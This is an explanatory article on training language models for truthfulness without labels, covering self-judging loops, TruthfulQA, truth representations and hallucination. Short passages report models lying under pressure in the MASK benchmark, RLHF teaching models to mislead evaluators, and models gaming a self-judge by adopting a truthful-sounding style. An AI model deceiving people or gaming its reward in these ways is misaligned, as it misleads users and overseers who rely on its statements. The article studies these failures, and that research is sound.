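# Self-Supervised Training for Truthful AI and Why It Can Fail

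## What is being proposed, and why train for truth without labels?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Several research groups have tried to make the answers more truthful without anyone labeling them true or false. Their training signal comes from the model's evaluations of its own answers, the agreement among those answers, or the model's internal states. This is partly circular, and whether it can work depends largely on what the model has already learned from earlier training.

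### How a language model is trained

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an immense amount of text and predicts how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right continuation. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of information, but so far it has been trained only to continue text as people tend to write it, which includes writing falsehoods.

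Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of the output they want and train it to produce similar output. Reinforcement learning instead gives the model's own answers a score, called a reward, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the reward is computed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. It usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem.

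Both kinds of reward come from outside the model. A verdict of true or false from a trusted outside source is called a ground-truth label, or in some papers a "golden label". A self-supervised signal needs no such verdicts, because a computer calculates it from unlabelled text or from the model's own outputs and internal states. Pre-training is the standard example. For later training, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests two "self-supervised proxy rewards". The first is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. The most common answer is a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The second is self-certainty, in which the reward grows as the model's predictions concentrate on a few possible next words instead of spreading evenly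 over the whole vocabulary.

Both quantities are only proxies for truth. The basic weakness, as *Co-RL* (2026) points out, is that the signal comes from the model being trained, so without an outside reference, training may reinforce the model's existing biases.

### Truthful and honest

In ordinary speech "truthful" and "honest" mean much the same. For AI systems the difference matters, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define the terms through three conditions on every statement S:

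- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is also truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will sincerely state falsehoods. A system that never states anything is both truthful and honest, so a developer has to ask for usefulness separately. In practice truthfulness comes in degrees, and Evans and colleagues count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

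These definitions are hard to apply because they rely on the word "believes". Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, the models of 2021 had. They also saw a loophole in requiring only honesty, because training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood. They therefore proposed truthfulness as the standard, which would require systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system of its time could have recognised as such. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

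*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. The benchmark then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a client with something to hide, and compares the model's statement with its belief. Across 27 models, the accuracy of beliefs correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), while honesty tended to fall as computation increased (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can have more accurate beliefs without reporting them more faithfully.

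A training signal that comes only from the model cannot add information the model lacks. At best, it can bring the model's answers into line with what the model has already worked out. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the same goal as a model whose text is "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". Researchers call this task unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has without giving it labels. The goal is therefore closer to honesty than to truthfulness, but most experiments measure truthfulness because answer keys are much easier to get than measurements of the model's beliefs.

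### The case for doing without human labels

Human labels contain mistakes, and a model trained on them can learn those mistakes. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to seek other signals, and they expect the problem to grow as models take on more complex work.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) paired blog posts by a man and a woman and asked people and models which was the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% of the time on the examples meant for training, where guessing would give 50%. A model using labels it had generated itself reached about 80%, the same as with the true labels and clearly better than with the human ones. This comparison was possible only because the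 bloggers had stated their gender, so the task is a stand-in for questions that nobody can answer. Guessing an author's gender also relies on statistical patterns in style, and the result does not establish that models hold unspoken answers to hard scientific questions.

Another complaint is that raters reward what convinces or pleases them, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing evaluators without making their answers more correct. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examines the code behind that result. In one task, the model had to answer questions about a long story, but the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples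 lacked the information needed for an answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not reward correctness, only arguments that sounded good.

The critics then reran one setting with the full stories, a newer model and some other fixes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators. They still regard it as clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

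Preference data support a similarly qualified conclusion. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three collections of human choices between model responses. For each collection, they measured the gap between the share of comparisons in which the preferred response validated the user more than its rival did and the share in which it validated the user less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But it reached 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claim, it was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. This is a partial test, because agreeing with a user is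 only one way of pleasing a rater. Still, how strongly ratings favour welcome falsehoods seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what instructions they are given.

Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that optimising human judgments would "probably go pretty far" in the short term. But he saw signs of the approach breaking down in WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looks up sources before it answers.

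The strongest reason to train without labels is that some questions are beyond the raters. Evans and colleagues compare a rater in this position to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Better pay or clearer instructions would not help. Developers can give raters AI assistance, or they can train a model on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that the effect carries over to hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. Self-supervised training goes further and removes the human verdict, though people still choose the questions, word the prompts and decide which logical rules the answers should obey.

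### Greenblatt's proposal

The simplest scheme of this kind came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher now at Redwood Research. On 23 October 2021 he posted a short note on LessWrong, an online forum. Greenblatt (2021), in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, proposed the following procedure for a pretrained model such as GPT-3:

1. Ask the model questions.
2. Ask a "judge" copy of the same model whether the answers are truthful.
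3. Train the answering model so that the judge labels its answers truthful more often.

Greenblatt borrowed the idea of a judge from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly. The TruthfulQA judge was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to grade answers, and it was used only for evaluation. Greenblatt's judge would have no such fine-tuning and would be used during training. The developer would need to supply only a set of questions.

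He suggested reinforcement learning for the last step. A commenter replied that fine-tuning the model on the answers the judge had accepted would be enough. Either way, the scheme can improve truthfulness only if the model is better at recognising a false answer than at avoiding one. This could be so, because the model answers a question by continuing a text, and a common misconception may be a likely continuation, whereas when it judges, it is prompted to assess truth. But both copies went through the same pre-training, and where they share a misconception, the judge will approve the error.

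Greenblatt added three extensions:

- **Better prompts:** train the model to answer a "harmful" prompt, which contains sample answers in the manner of a conspiracy theorist, as it answers a "helpful" prompt with truthful samples.
- **Citations:** search a collection such as Wikipedia for relevant passages and give them to the judge as support.
- **Adversarial questions:** have another model write the questions, and possibly train it to find those on which the other parts of the system are inconsistent.

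He called the basic approach "extremely naive" and presumed that it would improve truthfulness only a little, though he had little confidence in any forecast. He thought the model would probably adapt the style of its answers to appear more truthful to itself. The judge may approve an answer because it is true or because it has the tone and form that the judge associates with true answers. The reward is the same in both cases, so a rising score does not show which of the two the model has learned.

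Greenblatt also wondered whether any gain would extend beyond the training questions. He suggested testing this by comparing the effects of training on TruthfulQA's own questions and training on unrelated ones. One commenter was more hopeful and had heard of similar experiments that had helped, but could not cite any, and much of that work was unpublished.

Greenblatt planned some quick experiments, probably with a friend, and promised to post the results if he ran them. No follow-up seems to have appeared, and his forum posts and comments after the proposal are on other subjects. He later helped to mentor a related but broader project, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, which examined seven aspects of truth-seeking behaviour in models and found no training method that worked robustly across them. The project did not include the experiment he had described.

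### The families of method

Other researchers have since developed schemes, some similar to Greenblatt's and some quite different. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) surveys "self-rewarding" and "self-judging" training, in which a model evaluates its own candidate answers and learns from the evaluations. Most of that work aims to improve the general quality of answers, of which truth is one part. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) covers rewards based on agreement among a model's answers or on the model's certainty.

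Two further methods use logical consistency. Canavan and colleagues describe Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers passing through the model's layers as it processes text. The probe learns to classify contradictory statements in opposite ways, with high confidence. Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of true/false labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can each predict from the others, then fine-tunes the model on them.

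Each family of methods relies on an assumption about how truth shows up in a model. Something other than truth, such as what a typical person would believe, might fit that assumption equally well.

| Family | Source of the signal | What the training changes | Assumption about truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging | The model's verdicts on its own answers | The answering model | The model recognises false answers better than it avoids them |
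| Better prompts | The model's answers to a prompt that encourages accuracy | The same model's answers to other prompts | A good prompt brings out truer answers, and training can preserve the gain |
| Agreement or certainty | The match among repeated answers, or the model's confidence | The answering model | Answers that recur, or that the model gives with confidence, tend to be correct |
| Logical structure (CCS) | Activations for pairs of contradictory statements | A probe only | Truth is a prominent internal feature that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation |
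| Self-labelling (ICM) | Labels that fit together logically and predict one another | The model, through fine-tuning on the labels | For the model, true against false is the most coherent way to sort the statements |

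## Why does a model trained to predict text repeat falsehoods?

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text accurately, including the falsehoods that people often write. But text also has regularities that make it useful for the model to tell true statements from false ones, and the methods in the table depend on those regularities.

### The prediction loss

As a base model processes a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training algorithm then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual continuation. The loss, measured in nats, is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 4.61 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the whole collection of text.

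Suppose that 60% of texts about breaking a mirror say that it brings bad luck and 40% say that nothing happens, and that the preceding words give no clue which is coming. If the model gives "bad luck" a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the text.

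| Probability of "bad luck" | Probability of "nothing happens" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.85 |
| 1% | 99% | 2.77 |

A model that gives the true answer 99% probability has an average loss about four times the minimum, because 60% of the texts give a false answer, to which the model assigned at most 1% probability. The loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so if 60% of the texts gave the true answer instead, the same training would favour it.

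The preceding words usually give a clue to what comes next. Imagine that 60% of the passages come from folklore sites, where 90% continue with "bad luck", and the rest come from reference works, where only 15% do. The overall share of "bad luck" is still 60%. But a model that can recognise the kind of source from its style can match each share separately, which lowers its average loss from 0.67 to 0.36 nats. Training therefore favours a model that infers what kind of writer it is continuing. Such a model will repeat the superstition when the text reads like a folklore site, even if it gives the truth when the text reads like a reference work.

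### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. Other errors occur because the model hasn't learned that text well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. A larger model predicts text better, so it should make fewer errors of this second kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

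TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. A first batch was tried on the largest GPT-3, and most of the questions it answered correctly were dropped, which left 437. The other 380 were written without being tried on the model. "No comment" counted as truthful, and informativeness was scored separately.

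The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt instructing it to be truthful, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human baseline was 94%, based on one graduate student who answered 250 of the questions and could search the web. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the student.

Larger models were generally less truthful but more informative. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," which is true but useless. A mid-sized version said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

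Because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, the poor scores might have reflected some other weakness, such as trouble with odd phrasing. Three checks count against this explanation. The GPT-J family showed the same trend, though the researchers had not used it to select questions. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores. The checks could not rule out weaknesses that depend on a question's meaning.

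The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues had expected that much larger models would correct some falsehoods through better inference, but keep those where the false answer is far more common than any true one. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a revised version with two choices per question. In the accompanying post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, they reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to a human baseline. These models have also had extensive post-training, so their scores do not show how size alone affects a base model.

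A high score on TruthfulQA has also become weaker evidence of truthfulness. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project, found that surface cues still help identify true answers in the two-choice version. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. TruthfulQA results are still good evidence that the models of 2021 repeated popular misconceptions, but they are much weaker evidence about current models.

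### Truthful and untruthful writers

The original experiments also showed how much truthfulness depends on the prompt. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on about 20% of the questions. Telling it to be truthful raised this to 58%, and a "harmful" prompt like the one in Greenblatt's proposal lowered it to 12.5%. For a question about which conditions the sweetener aspartame causes, the model's answer with the prompt to be truthful was that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. With the harmful prompt, its answer was a list that began with cancer and diabetes. But the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed with the prompt, so much of the improvement came from non-committal answers.

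*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation for such shifts. No writer is right about everything, so a model with a general notion of truth must connect writers who are reliable on different subjects. These writers may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. According to the hypothesis, the model groups them into a "truthful persona", infers from the context whether it is continuing a writer of that kind, and answers accordingly.

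They first tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and trained probes on its activations from before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 100% is perfect. This was better than chance, and it held in five of the six largest question categories, so the probes were not relying on the topic alone. The probes may still have detected the style of a question or a false assumption in it.

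In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. According to an automated judge, truthfulness rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, and a fifth of the TruthfulQA data worked as well as four-fifths, as one would expect if the training brings out a way of answering the model already has.

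Other measurements from this experiment are less favourable. Human graders found that truthfulness rose from 32% to 58%. On 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark, it rose only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. Training on false answers lowered it to 31% on those questions. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from the model learning a habit of answering "no", which is often the correct answer there.

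The third experiment used small models trained from scratch on equations from artificial writers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, every writer was reliable on a different set of operators. Only models trained on the first version generalised consistently, giving the true answer on a fourth operator for a writer who had been reliable on three others.

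Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from these models' activations, whichever kind of writer the model was continuing. The models seem to compute both answers and then select one. If large models work the same way, later training would mainly need to change the selection, which is easier than teaching new facts. Joshi and colleagues left testing this in large models to future work.

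The artificial setting was easier than real text in some ways, because a label identified the writer of each equation and the true and false answers were equally hard to compute. The experiments also do not show which features truthful writers share. If the main one is a formal tone, a model could learn to produce confident, encyclopedic falsehoods. Another possible explanation is that the model learns from fact-checking sites, which mark some claims as true or false. Even if the hypothesis is right, a model could not extend truthfulness to subjects on which none of its training text is truthful.

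### How representations of truth arise

A model may also track truth without relying on style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

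They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as factual or not. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have this label 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This support is indirect because the labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than false claims by the article.

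Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which each example consists of two subjects with their attributes, such as France's capital with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of example it is processing lowers its loss on the second attribute by

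H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This saving is 0.69 nats when half the examples are true, but only about 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model learned to distinguish true examples from false ones. It first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches of training data. Its activations began to separate the true and false examples only after about 7,500 batches.

The mechanism compares what the model has memorised with what the text contains. When the first subject and its attribute match, parts of their internal representations cancel out, leaving a shorter vector. The model's normalisation step then rescales that vector to a standard length, which amplifies what remains, so the model predicts the second attribute with more confidence. When they do not match, less cancels out and the prediction stays more spread out.

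The behavior of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model trained on ordinary text, fits this account, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the same mechanism. When a simple factual sentence followed false statements instead of true ones, the probability of the correct ending fell by a factor of about 4.5. A probe could still separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When the researchers added the average difference between "true" and "false" activations to the model's activations, the correct ending tended to become more probable, even after false statements. Such internal information about truth would help explain why probes can sometimes be more accurate than a model's answers.

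However, in the artificial language, the true attribute is the one that usually appears with its subject. By that standard, a misconception that most texts share would count as true, and so would the mirror superstition at 60%. The false attributes were also random, whereas different people often make the same mistake.

### Training on contradictory text

Whether a model repeats errors seems to depend considerably on whether they are random or systematic. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When all the errors followed one false rule, the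 model gave it 49%, and models of other sizes showed no preference for the truth either.

A model may repeat falsehoods because it can learn a consistent false rule much as it learns the true one, whereas it cannot predict random errors from the problem. It then favors the more frequent rule. When solutions under the false rule outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%.

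The 59% figure depends on a stricter measurement than earlier work used. The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. If an error can take ten forms, a model that only matches frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison even though the model has no preference for truth. On the usual test, the same 86-million-parameter model chose the correct solution 87% of the time. Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all possible errors, and as a result withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper.

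The contrast between random and consistent errors also appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The evidence comes from one author's preprint, mostly on formal mathematics. In one exception, the correct solution kept a small advantage, at 55.6%, over a consistent false rule of a different design. Thousands of pages state a popular superstition in much the same form, so it resembles a consistent rule more than a random error. If the result carries over to ordinary text, pre-training offers little protection against such superstitions.

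### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Some of the falsehoods that models produce appear in no training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper argues that pre-training would produce such errors, commonly called hallucinations, even if every training text were correct.

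The argument turns text generation into a sorting task. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and take a mixture that is half valid texts and half random errors. Any language model can sort this mixture if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the sorting goes badly, the model must also make errors when it generates text:

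error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, compares how often texts above the threshold occur in the model's output and in the training data. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the prediction loss. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and predict text badly.

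Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was missing from its training text. The sorting error is then close to one half, and the formula implies that nearly every date the model produces for such a person will be wrong. To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use the share that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had derived a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which the later paper extends to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

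In this line of work, "hallucination" can mean something different from "falsehood". In *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the 2023 paper, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something that is not in Wikipedia. Under this definition, a true new discovery would be a hallucination, but a superstition copied from the training text would not. The 2025 paper avoids this mismatch by assuming that all the training text is valid. It discusses copied misconceptions separately, without formal analysis, and notes that post-training reduces some of them.

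Invented facts and common misconceptions need different remedies. A model that invents a birthday may give a different date each time it is asked, so a method that compares repeated answers can detect the error. A misconception that dominates the training text is likely to appear in every answer, so the same method would probably miss it.

Pre-training also helps to explain why a base model seldom outputs "I don't know". The model learns to produce that answer about as often as it appears in the training text. Post-training could change this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading.

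"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a test should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. A self-supervised reward needs a similar rule, because training encourages guessing if wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero. Giving "I don't know" full marks, as TruthfulQA does for truthfulness, instead encourages the model to avoid answering.

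## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

In Greenblatt's scheme, a copy of the model judges the model's answers. This judge can be wrong quite often and still help, as long as it approves the true answer to a given question more often than the false ones.

### The judge loop

The loop runs as follows:

1. The model answers each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ.
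2. The judge receives the question with one proposed answer and has to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gives to "(A)" is its estimate that the answer is true.
3. Training makes the answers with high estimates more likely.
4. The developer repeats these steps with the new model.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this kind of prompt and named the estimate P(True).

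In the training step, the developer can fine-tune the model on only the answers whose P(True) passes a threshold, or use P(True) as the reward in reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving far from the old model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the higher-rated answer more likely relative to the lower-rated one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe both filtering and reinforcement learning with one formula:

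new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × weight

In filtering, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the weight is exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How each round changes the odds

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain question. Let a(y) be the acceptance rate of y, the share of its occurrences that the judge accepts. This rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, because the same answer comes in different wordings and the verdict may vary with them. Among the accepted answers, the share of y is

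p′(y) = p(y) a(y) / A

where A is the overall acceptance rate, the sum of p(y) a(y) over all answers. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce these shares exactly. Dividing the formula for a myth, m, by the formula for the truth, t, removes A:

p′(m) / p′(t) = [p(m) / p(t)] × [a(m) / a(t)]

Each round of training multiplies the odds between two answers by the ratio of their acceptance rates. A frozen judge doesn't change between rounds, so this ratio is the same in every round.

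Suppose a model asked about broken mirrors repeats the superstition 60% of the time and tells the truth 40% of the time, so the odds favor the myth by 1.5 to 1. If the judge accepts the myth 70% of the time and the truth 50%, each round of training on the accepted answers multiplies those odds by 1.4. The odds rise to 2.1 and then 2.94, and the myth's share of answers rises to 68% and then 75%. If the acceptance rates are swapped, the truth's odds grow by the same factor, and its share rises from 40% to 48% and then 57%.

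| Rounds | Myth's share if the judge favours the myth | Overall acceptance | Truth's share if the judge favours the truth | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 62% | 40% | 58% |
| 1 | 68% | 64% | 48% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| 10 | 98% | 70% | 95% | 69% |

The overall acceptance rate, which is the score a developer would watch during training, rises in both cases. In general, one round changes it from A to A + V/A, where V is the variance of the acceptance rates among the model's answers. Variance is never negative, so under these assumptions the score cannot fall, even when the model is becoming less truthful.

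A judge can also be useful even if it rejects most true answers. If it accepts 10% of true answers but only 5% of false ones, each round doubles the odds of a true answer. A judge that accepts 99% of true answers and 90% of false ones multiplies those odds by only 1.1. If the model never produces the true answer, no judge can help, because the loop only redistributes probability among answers the model already gives.

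When P(True) is the reward, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the myth over the truth by exp((r_m − r_t)/β), where r_m and r_t are the rewards for the myth and the truth, and β is the strength of the penalty. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the factor is about 1.2 if β is 1 and 7.4 if β is 0.1. With the weaker penalty, a single round of training could raise the myth's probability from 60% to 92%.

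If the developer updates the judge along with the model, the ratio changes too. If the judge accepts each answer as often as the model currently gives it, the odds of the myth square in every round, and its share of the answers rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and then 96%. A frozen judge with the same initial ratio would take three rounds to reach 84%, instead of two. Real judges need not behave like this, but the example shows how an updated judge can speed up an error that it helped to create.

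An updated judge can also improve. *StraTA* (2026) trains models on multi-step tasks. Over 50 training steps, a model's accuracy at identifying its own faulty steps rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, with GPT-5.5 as the reference. But the training also rewarded task success, as measured by a reliable outside check, and gave the model's self-judgment only a small weight. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge would improve without such a check.

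### When is judging easier than answering?

The generation-verification gap is Song and colleagues' term for the improvement from filtering, measured as the accuracy of the answers after the judge's reweighting minus the accuracy of the model's ordinary answers. In the mirror example, a judge that favours the truth raises accuracy from 40% to 48%, a gap of about 8 percentage points, while one that favours the myth has a gap of −8 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap slightly differently. The judge picks one answer from several, and the gap is how much more often its choice is correct than a single answer would be.

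In some tasks, checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, one can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers. But a model still has to be able to do the checking. Song and colleagues gave base models small Sudoku puzzles and found that only the largest models benefited from filtering answers by their own verdicts. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. Filtering made almost no difference for the three smaller Qwen-2 models.

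The experiments sampled 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. On mathematics problems, the largest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 2 to 2.5 points with any one of the three ways of asking for a verdict, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The relative gap grew with pre-training compute, provided the judge reasoned before giving a score.

For recall of facts, by contrast, the gap stayed below 1 point even as accuracy rose with model size. Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters correctly answered 14%, 29% and 41% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the fact or lacks it, so checking its own answer adds little.

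Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify this conclusion in *The Future of Facts*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, but in most of them this gap closed as training continued. So a gap can exist for facts the model has seen a few times, but tends to be absent for facts it knows well or has hardly seen.

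Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. By the odds formula, a judge with these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% in one round. That estimate is probably too high, because the wrong scores came from the researchers. In self-training, the judge has to catch the model's own mistakes, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Davidson and colleagues did not test training on the verdicts.

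A judge can also fail on facts that have changed. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on new answers to the same questions, the models produced the new answers but accepted both the new and the old at similar rates. Training on these verdicts would therefore do little to remove an outdated answer.

We can't learn much about popular misconceptions from either study. These appear many times in a model's training data, but often stated as true, so more exposure doesn't necessarily make the model a better judge. The "truthful persona" hypothesis gives some reason for hope, since a request to assess an answer may resemble a fact-check more than a folklore site. Researchers have to measure whether this is enough to make the model favour the truth for each kind of question.

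Even where a gap exists, repeated training soon shrinks it. In Song and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The odds formula explains why. As one answer takes over, the judge has less and less to choose between, even if that answer is false. The chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct also fell in the experiments, so the model was losing correct answers that it had given only rarely.

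### Self-assessed truth

Kadavath and colleagues gave the first extensive evidence that a model's verdicts on its own answers help predict whether those answers are correct. They tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, missing words in stories, arithmetic, GSM8K and programming. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being correct, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The advantage grew with model size, even though larger models also make subtler mistakes.

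The verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. Without any examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were correct. Adding examples helped, but the examples included the correct verdicts, so even this method used a few labels. Showing the judge five of the model's answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

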